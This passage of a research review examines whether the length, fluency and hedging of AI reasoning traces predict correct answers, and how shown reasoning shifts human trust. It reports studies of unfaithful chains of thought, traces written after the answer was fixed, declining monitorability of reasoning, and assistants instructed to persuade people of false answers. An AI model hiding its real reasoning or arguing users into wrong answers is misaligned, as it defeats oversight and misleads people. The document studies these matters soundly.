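*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested fluency more directly. One way to get a better answer from a model is to generate several and pick the one with the highest confidence, measured by the probability the model assigns to the words of the whole chain. Kim and Kim generated ten chains per question and checked whether this measure depends on the logic connecting the steps. In one test, they scored each step with the earlier steps hidden from the model. In another, they shuffled the steps, so that "solve for x" might come before "identify the equation". Each sentence still read smoothly,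 but the argument no longer followed a logical order.

In most cases, the measure picked right answers almost as often as before, though the paper's text and tables disagree about the exact figures. Kim and Kim conclude that this kind of confidence mainly reflects how fluent each sentence is and the probability the model already assigned to such text. They also built a measure that compares the scores with and without the links between steps, and it picked right answers more often.

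That is the clearest link between fluency and confidence in this research, but it is a narrow one. The average probability a model assigns to the words in a text is almost a definition of how fluent the text is for that model, so it is unsurprising that fluency affects it. Stated confidence could behave quite differently. The closest test is Yoon and colleagues' removal of hedges, but hedging is more a matter of tone than of readability.

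## Do the length and polish of a trace show whether the answer is right?

A long, smooth or doubt-free trace should make a reader more confident only if such traces accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Researchers have checked this for several features of traces. Length is the best studied, and it is more often a sign of trouble than of care.

### Longer traces, more errors

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with models trained to imitate long chains of thought and models trained further with reinforcement learning. On two sets of graduate-level questions, accuracy was lower for longer chains. Stated confidence also fell as chains got longer, most clearly in DeepSeek R1, so the models' confidence partly reflected the difficulty they had with the questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) showed no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens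 and rose modestly beyond that in the smaller models.

In *U-Space* (2026), which pools results from three models, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the question set. But the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped too much for length to show whether any single answer was right.

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) used trace length as a confidence score, with shorter traces counting as more confident. They tested six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten question sets. On average, length separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the models' stated confidence did. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.73, meaning the right answer had the shorter trace in about 73% of right–wrong pairs. Adding the two scores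 beat either one alone in 110 of 120 tests of the larger models, so length contains some information that stated confidence does not.

People tend to be more confident in an answer when it comes with a longer explanation. If they do this with traces from one model at one setting, they will adjust their confidence in the wrong direction.

This is compatible with the finding by Mei and colleagues that more reasoning effort usually raises accuracy. They increased the effort on the same questions, while these studies keep the setting fixed and compare different questions. A student given three hours for an exam instead of one will probably do better, but she is still most likely to get wrong the questions that take her longest.

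A long trace also doesn't show that the model knew anything relevant. Zeng and colleagues gave their models two sets of factual questions. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined to answer 2,492 times, while two reasoning models of the same size declined 76 and 63 times. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right less than 4% of the time. Their expected calibration errors (ECE) on these questions were 0.72 and 0.65. With accuracy that low, their average stated confidence must have been around 70%. The full-size DeepSeek R1 correctly answered only 11.4% of the questions its ordinary counterpart had declined.

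### Hard questions produce both

Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so length could predict errors without indicating anything about the quality of a particular trace.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with short traces and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones with long traces and gets 50 right. Over all 200 answers, length has an AUROC of 0.74 for predicting correctness, about the same as in OpenThinker2. Among the hard questions alone, every trace is long, so length can't separate right answers from wrong ones and its AUROC is 0.5. Trace length could still help someone who can't judge how hard a question is, but someone who already knows it is hard would count the difficulty twice by also treating the long trace as a sign of error.

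Devic and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by using 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted into levels. Trace length still predicted correctness better than chance within every level. But the levels are coarse, and GPT-4o's ratings may not match how hard the problems are for the model being tested.

A stricter test compares several traces for the same problem. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, had a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters write 16 traces for each of 500 problems, then looked at the problems it solved only some of the time. The right trace was shorter than the wrong one 72% of the time on competition problems and 64% of the time on grade-school ones. So difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between length and correctness, at least for this model, although the 72% figure is based on only 31 problems.

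Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models on 1,171 problems and found that the length of a trace was a much better guide to whether the answer was right on open-ended mathematics than on multiple choice.

| Study | Traces compared | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Devic and colleagues | One 32-billion-parameter model, across different questions | 0.62–0.81 |
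| Althoubi | Eight models, across different open-ended mathematics problems | 0.76–0.97 |
| Althoubi | The same models, across different multiple-choice questions | 0.52–0.80 |
| Mallappa | One small model, same competition problem | 0.72 |
| Mallappa | The same model, same grade-school problem | 0.64 |

The two larger studies differ on where the link between length and correctness comes from. Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training creates it, because length was nearly useless in the ordinary model they started from. Althoubi found that length predicted correctness about equally well with and without reasoning on a set of competition problems. The average AUROC was 0.87 for models that reasoned and 0.88 for those that didn't, and the best single result came from Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi's explanation, which would reconcile the two results,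 is that length has to vary before it can predict anything. Solutions to competition problems vary a lot in length, while ordinary models' answers to knowledge questions are mostly short and similar in length.

Another possible cause is a quirk of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Gai and colleagues modified. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty. Devic and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters using a version without this division, and its wrong answers to trivia questions still had longer traces than its right ones (1,314 characters against 1,003 on average). The average AUROC of length was 0.59 after this training, up from 0.56 before it. The quirk probably isn't the whole cause, but the experiment produced only a weak version of the effect.

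Measures that seem to be about something else can also reflect length. Mallappa mainly set out to audit DeepConf, which selects promising chains by the model's confidence in each token as it writes. DeepConf averages this confidence over stretches of 2,048 tokens and scores the chain by its lowest stretch. Ranking the chains by length alone did better than this score on the competition problems and about equally well on the grade-school ones. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.49 on the competition problems and 0.52 on the grade-school ones, which is about chance.

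The reason is that token confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer chain has more chances to reach a low point. As chains on competition mathematics problems grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in their least confident stretch fell by 0.74 on DeepConf's scale. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the confidence values within each chain, which removes the drift. DeepConf's reported gains came from much larger models on harder problems, which this audit didn't test.

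### Reasoning past a right answer

Some long traces reach the right answer and then end with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after every step and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3 got 58.3% of problems right on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when it reasoned to its natural end. If it had stopped at the first point where its forced answer was right, it would have scored 91.7%. On GPQA's science questions, stopping at that point would have raised its score from 55.8% to 77.9%.

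In one of the paper's examples, a vision-language model must predict what happens to a food web if the gulls disappear. It first answers correctly that krill would decrease, then changes its answer to herring, even though it explains that herring would increase.

Nobody can use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also gives models credit for any passing guess that is correct. Qwen3's traces on AIME averaged more than 370 steps, each of them a chance to hit on the right answer, and on GPQA a model that wavers among four options will often land on the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the problem was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the reverse of what luck would predict. This counts against luck as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out good guesses that the model had no strong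 reason to keep. Scalena and colleagues found that models often make short-lived guesses before they settle, and dropping one of those is different from abandoning a solution. The 33-point gap on AIME should therefore be read as an upper limit on what models lose by continuing.

The researchers tried stopping vision-language models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, but this didn't recover the loss. Average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. A reader therefore has no simple rule for telling where a trace should have ended, and can't assume the last round of checking improved on what came before.

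### Doubt, repetition and other wording

Counting words such as "maybe" can help predict errors, but the count may only reflect length, since longer traces contain more of almost every word. In Devic and colleagues' data, the count of a single well-chosen word, usually "maybe", predicted errors about as well as length did. Althoubi counted hedges in Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition problems and got an AUROC of 0.81. Removing the effect of length lowered it to 0.47, about chance, which suggests the hedge count had worked because it was a rough measure of length.

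The number of hedges per token is a better test than the total number, and it differs slightly between right and wrong answers. In Mallappa's grade-school problems, wrong chains had 7.7 words like "Wait" per thousand tokens and right ones had 6.9. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which controls for length and for the particular problem, found denser hedging in wrong answers on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, but the difference on a second task was not significant.

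The same analysis includes two rough measures of polish: how often a trace repeats phrases and how varied its vocabulary is. On the second task, wrong answers tended to come with more repetition and less varied vocabulary. On the visual puzzles, repetition was not significantly related to correctness, and traces with more varied vocabulary were slightly more likely to end in a wrong answer. Neither measure was a reliable sign of a right answer on both tasks.

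In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviors in 15,282 traces from 15 fairly small models. Doubt appeared in 25–85% of reasoning models' traces, depending on the test, and in 4–28% of ordinary models' traces. Among text-only models, traces with doubt were right 14 percentage points less often than traces without it. But when the researchers compared traces for the same problem, the difference disappeared in a small reasoning model and was 9 points in its ordinary counterpart. Doubt in a reasoning model's trace may therefore mostly indicate that the problem is hard.

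On the same problem, the reasoning model's traces that corrected an earlier step were right 27 percentage points more often than those that didn't. A trace with no corrections is easier to read, but this result gives no reason to trust it more.

The strongest predictor of a correct answer in the study was whether a model's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Text-only models were right in 99.6% of the traces that GPT-4o judged to be well matched and in 20.0% of the others. However, GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it made these judgments, and it is easy to call confidence well founded after learning that the answer is right. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't expect to tell right answers from wrong ones nearly as well.

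A sign that one model's answer is right may not be reliable for another model. *SELFDOUBT* describes stated confidence and trace length as inconsistent across models, and proposes comparing the doubts in a trace with its explicit checks instead.

### Right answers with invalid steps

A trace is valid if its steps actually lead from the question to the answer. Validity should be much better evidence that the answer is right than length or tone, but it is difficult to check automatically in ordinary text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial grade-school mathematics problems, for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use.

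In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs per manatee, the model should add 21 glands to 18 other organs. If it uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it gets the same total because both numbers are 21. The arithmetic is correct and the final answer can be too, even though it makes no sense to add manatees to organs.

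The researchers trained models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces, and then tested them on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Answers right | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, about half of the invalid traces that reached right answers passed every check of form and arithmetic. To find the fault, a reader would have to go back to the problem and check whether each step used the right quantity.

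These models had 124 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the percentages can't be carried over to current systems. The result also covers only right answers, so it doesn't show how many *wrong* ones come with a clean-looking trace. The experiment does show that a model trained only on valid traces can still produce invalid ones on unfamiliar problems.

A trace can also help a model without being readable. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled into word fragments. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. With 10% scrambled, accuracy was about as high as with clean traces, even on the hardest problems. None of the traces written by the models trained on scrambled text passed the validity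 check.

Larger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues found that, on competition mathematics, reasoning models got the right answer in 40.8% of the traces in which GPT-4o marked at least one failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. The possible failures included a "lucky guess", which is right by definition, so these rates somewhat overstate how often models recover from mistakes. Still, a flaw in a trace is a reason to doubt the answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

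### Unfaithful is not the same as wrong

A trace is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a plausible chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in reasoning models, which could use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

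In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when nine models arrived at their answers on seven sets of problems. After each step of a trace, they estimated from the model's internal activations how much probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted anything above 30% as commitment. They then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Internal commitment and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they classified, 58.0% were steps the model wrote after its internal answer had stabilized. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy, so most of them seem to have contributed nothing to the result.

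A weakness of the measure is that it follows the *correct* answer rather than the model's own. If a model never finds or writes down the correct answer, every step counts as agreement. The score therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was good. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters got 98.3% of one set of planning problems right, but its text and its internal answer agreed at only 33% of steps.

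An unfaithful trace isn't necessarily wrong. A mathematician may guess a result and prove it later. Her proof doesn't describe how she found the result, but it can still be sound, and anyone with the training can check it. A trace can also be faithful but worthless. The trace about John Mylopoulos, for example, may be an accurate record of a model guessing.

The faithfulness of a trace matters most to readers who can't check its steps. A reader who checks every step is relying on the argument itself, so it makes little difference where the argument came from. A reader who can't check them may trust the answer because the model seems to have considered several alternatives and rejected them. That is a reason for confidence only if the alternatives played some part in producing the answer.

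The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. In models that can do this, a short trace no longer suggests an easy question, so the link between trace length and errors may not hold. Researchers have measured that link mostly in small open models.

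## Does seeing the reasoning make people accept more wrong answers?

Seeing the reasoning often makes people accept more wrong answers, but they usually accept more right answers too. How mistaken the extra trust is depends on which increase is larger.

Few experiments on this question used real traces. Palod and colleagues showed people raw traces from DeepSeek R1. Other researchers used explanations that a model wrote for an answer already chosen, short rewrites of a trace, or conversations in which a model argued for an assigned answer. The results from these substitutes apply fairly directly to the polished explanation in a chatbot's reply, but less directly to a chain of thought.

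### Longer explanations of the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions (answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2) or to trivia questions (answered by GPT-4o). The models picked their answers before explaining them.

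In one experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. The table compares the participants' confidence with the models' own, which the researchers took from token probabilities.

| Model | ECE: model | ECE: people | AUROC: model | AUROC: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

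People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions most of their error was overconfidence. Some of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers picked the questions. They wanted a mix of easy and hard ones, so GPT-4o got only 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who knew roughly how accurate it usually is would have been overconfident on the chosen questions. But the selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about as well on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

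Everyone in that experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show that explanations caused the overconfidence. In another experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were most confident after long explanations and least confident after the nine-word version. The evidence for both differences was strong. The data favored a difference between long and short explanations over no difference by a factor of 25, and a difference between short explanations and the nine-word version by a factor of over 100.

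The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Each question appeared about equally often at every length, so length was unrelated to whether the answer was right, and a careful reader would have ignored it. This is the cleanest evidence that longer text by itself inflates readers' confidence.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found no such effect of length. They had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants first saw ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For each new candidate, they then saw ratings of education and experience, made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned a small bonus each time they were right. One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking"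 before the recommendation. Another saw brief reasoning with one argument, and a third saw longer reasoning with three.

After the first 20 candidates, participants also got a rating of each candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, people know more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
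| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% |

These increases look small because most people agreed with the AI anyway, but extensive reasoning reduced disagreements by nearly a fifth in each half of the experiment.

In both studies, giving some reasons persuaded people more than giving none. The results differ only on whether giving more reasons persuaded them further. This may be because Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability, while Chen and colleagues counted yes-or-no decisions, and someone who goes from 70% to 75% sure makes the same decision. The difference may also come from what participants could compare. Everyone in the Steyvers experiment saw all three lengths, so a long explanation stood out beside a nine-word one, whereas each of Chen's participants saw the same amount of reasoning throughout.

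Chen's "no difference" result is also imprecise. With shared information, the 1.3-point effect of brief reasoning had a p-value of 0.053, which implies a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If the margin is similar for the 0.7-point gap between brief and extensive reasoning, the true gap could be as large as 2 points, which equals the whole measured effect of showing extensive reasoning. So length probably raises readers' confidence somewhat but may rarely change what they decide.

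Chen and colleagues didn't really show people Gemini's reasoning, either. They had a model rewrite the raw text as reasons supporting the final decision, in the voice of someone still working it out. They also ruled out brief versions that called the case "difficult to decide". Readers therefore saw a one-sided argument that looked like deliberation.

### Right answers and wrong ones

Agreeing more with an AI does no harm when the AI is right, but Chen and colleagues argue that it did harm when participants knew something the AI didn't. Getting the personality rating, which the AI lacked, raised people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning made people use their own knowledge less.

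That is plausible, but the gain can also be smaller because people start from a higher level, even if they finish at the same one. The researchers also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. So the shrinking gain overstates how many extra mistakes people made in the second half.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, examined right and wrong AI answers separately. Their 308 participants answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from "Theta", a made-up AI system that was right half the time. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT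 why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct.

In the next table, "accepted" means that a participant gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance percentages. As before, d′ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept answers.

| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
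|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is why d′ is negative. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

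Adding an explanation raised acceptance by 11 points for right answers and by about 5 for wrong ones. Most of this is because people became more willing to accept answers in general, a shift in bias (c) of 0.25 with a margin of error of roughly 0.16. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose by 0.17, but with a margin of about 0.3, so the explanations may not have improved people's judgment at all.

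Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to ask one after 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures dropped to 28%. The drop matters for wrong answers because a follow-up question is one of the few ways a user could discover the mistake.

### Raw traces

Palod and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this question. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. There were five conditions of about 25 people each.

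| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

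In the paper's own figures, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, so d′ rose from 0.16 to 0.57. This doesn't fit the paper's summary, which calls traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The paper also says that traces and explanations increased false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) compared with seeing only the answer, but its figures show lower false trust in all four other conditions.

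The opposite conclusion, that traces help people judge answers, would be premature. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments and has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. The increase in d′ is about 0.4, with a margin of about 0.5. The shift in c is 0.2, with a margin of about 0.25. Either could be zero. The increase of almost 15 points in acceptance of right answers barely exceeds its margin of 13, and the true effect on wrong answers could be a rise or a fall of up to 14 points. (These margins treat all judgments as independent, which they aren't quite, since each person made eight and everyone saw the same four problems among them.)

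A raw trace might help a little, because traces for wrong answers tend to be longer and contain more doubt, which a reader could notice. Participants said whether each trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful, but only 35.6% of the others. The paper's percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. So a trace that seemed unhelpful was a weak sign of a wrong answer, but people treated it as a strong one. However, participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

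People rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the model got its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model had written the explanations without seeing the reasoning. An explanation can therefore make readers feel that they understand how a model got its answer even when it has no connection to the model's reasoning.

Before showing each answer, the researchers also asked participants whether they knew how to solve the problem. Among people who said they couldn't, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 58.9% with a trace, 57.0% with a summary and 51.2% with a one-sided explanation. Among those who might have solved it with more time, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 61.7% with a trace, but only to 51.8% with a summary. People who said they knew the answer did best without help, at 80.0%, and got 63.6% with a trace, which has little to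 offer people who already know the answer and can lead them to change their minds. These groups are small, and some of the percentages seem to come from only one or two dozen judgments.

### Reasons to doubt the answer

An explanation written to support an answer does little to help readers reject that answer. Several of the experiments also tested information that could count against the answer.

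Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write reasons why an answer might be right, followed by reasons why it might be wrong. People who saw both accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate in any condition. The researchers call this the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right from wrong, but d′ was 0.54, practically the same as with a raw trace, and overall accuracy was 60.4% in both. The two conditions differed in bias. Traces seem to have made people more inclined to accept answers, while arguments on both sides left them about as inclined as they were with the answer alone.

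This fits the psychology experiments in which people had to think of reasons against their own answer, but the counterarguments these readers saw were often weak. For the calculus problem, where the answer was right, the model wrote that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or make a sign error while integrating by parts, but it didn't say that either had happened. A reader might find such a list reassuring, because a model that had found a real mistake would presumably have named it. The approach also didn't clearly help the people who needed it most, those who couldn't solve the problem. Their accuracy was 56.7% and their false trust was 45.9%, both slightly worse than with a trace.

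Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Without an explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%, and the difference between those two effects was statistically significant. Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. The links also led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links from a chatbot.

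When an explanation accompanied the links, acceptance of wrong answers went back up to 76.9%. People also clicked the links slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance. A persuasive explanation may cancel much of the benefit of citing sources.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones, so some readers did notice. But people accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradictory explanation reduced acceptance only slightly compared with giving none. The researchers found these contradictions rather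 than planting them, and there were only three, so the differences could be due to the particular questions.

The wording of an explanation can also make readers doubt it. Steyvers and colleagues had three models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three, readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty. This wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate what would happen if it were related, the researchers kept only the judgments in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low.

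| Model | People's ECE: default | People's ECE: matched | People's AUROC: default | People's AUROC: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Both measures improved for every model, though people's judgments still separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. The result is a simulation, because nobody used a system that worked this way. The researchers also picked the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. With GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cutoffs they tried gave a smaller improvement, with an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649.

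Asking a model to explain why it isn't sure can change the content of its explanation as well as the tone. In one example, GPT-3.5 began by doubting answer A and ended by stating that the correct answer was D. A further experiment with 81 people mostly avoided this problem by having the models rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar.

Better-calibrated readers didn't become better at answering the questions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

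### Assistants that are always wrong

People who use the same assistant every day might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants had conversations with an assistant rather than reading its reasoning traces. The assistant was told to persuade them of an assigned answer and was allowed to make false statements. The experiments show how much a fluent argument can persuade people who have good reason to be suspicious.

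In each experiment, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an advisor. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

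In the first experiment, 123 students talked with GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, GPT-4.5 changed the minds of 95% of the students for whom it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong on all four. Among another 128 students who weren't told the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%, so GPT-4.5's earlier accuracy made almost no difference.

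A third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of the assistant. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint claiming to give the correct answer. The table gives the share of students who gave up their right answer.

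| What students got | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Across all conditions, 42% of the students who had a conversation switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw a hint. The hint and the conversation supported the same answers, so the difference comes from the arguing. Of the experiments here, this one gives the strongest evidence that hearing an argument makes people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected.

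The effect was probably larger than it would be in normal use, for two reasons. The assistant was trying to persuade the students, whereas an ordinary chatbot isn't usually instructed to defend its mistakes and might give way if the user objects. The students also had no money at stake.

In the second experiment, students whose assistant had always been wrong perceived more mistakes than those whose assistant had always been right, but they didn't act on this. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback showed that the assistant had been wrong. Outside a laboratory, people often get such feedback late or not at all.

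Jones and colleagues found that students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave better initial answers but were no harder to persuade. Students who liked effortful thinking tended to be modestly harder to persuade. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers about it.

### More acceptance or better judgment?

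The same conversations also improved people's judgment in some conditions. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who got no feedback discussed questions they were mostly sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. With a bare hint, they did so 25% of the time if it was right and 32% if it was wrong. Arguing raised acceptance of wrong answers by 16 points and of right ones by 56. In signal detection terms, students were much more willing to accept the assistant's answer (c fell from about 0.6 to −0.4) and much better at telling when they should (d′ rose from about −0.2 to 0.9).

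The improvement depended on how sure people were initially. Pooling the opening and closing conversations of all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that right answers had an advantage of about 1 point over wrong ones among people who were 50% sure of their own answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% sure. Someone with firm and correct beliefs about a subject can notice when an argument conflicts with them, but most people consult a chatbot about things they don't already know, so they have no firm beliefs to compare its argument with.

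The evidence suggests that seeing the reasoning makes those readers more likely to accept an answer, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On questions that few people could answer, Kim and colleagues found mostly a shift in bias toward acceptance. Longer explanations in the Steyvers experiment raised confidence without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod's participants may be an exception, since raw traces seemed to help even those who couldn't solve the problems, but that experiment is too small to settle the question.

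Whether higher acceptance is bad depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people accept answers at the rates Kim and colleagues measured for answers without sources. If the AI is right half the time, adding explanations to 1,000 answers leads people to accept about 55 more right ones and 23 more wrong ones. If it is right 90% of the time, they accept about 99 more right answers and only 5 more wrong ones. So an explanation that mostly makes people more willing to accept answers is worthwhile with a very accurate model, unless a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good. It does more harm than good on questions the model usually gets wrong, and these readers have little ability to tell which questions those are.

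## Can people find the errors in a fluent trace?

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to check the argument for it. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's answer that correctly said Miami is not on the American West Coast. One version of the reasoning began by stating that Miami "is located in the state of California", then placed the city on the Atlantic and concluded that it isn't on the West Coast. A reader could catch the mistake and still sensibly accept the answer, so acceptance doesn't show whether someone noticed the error.

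Acceptance rates can't show how well people check reasoning. To measure that, researchers plant an error at a known place and ask people whether the reasoning contains an error, and sometimes where it is. They also need to include reasoning without errors, because a reader who objects to everything will catch every mistake.

### Missing steps and false ones

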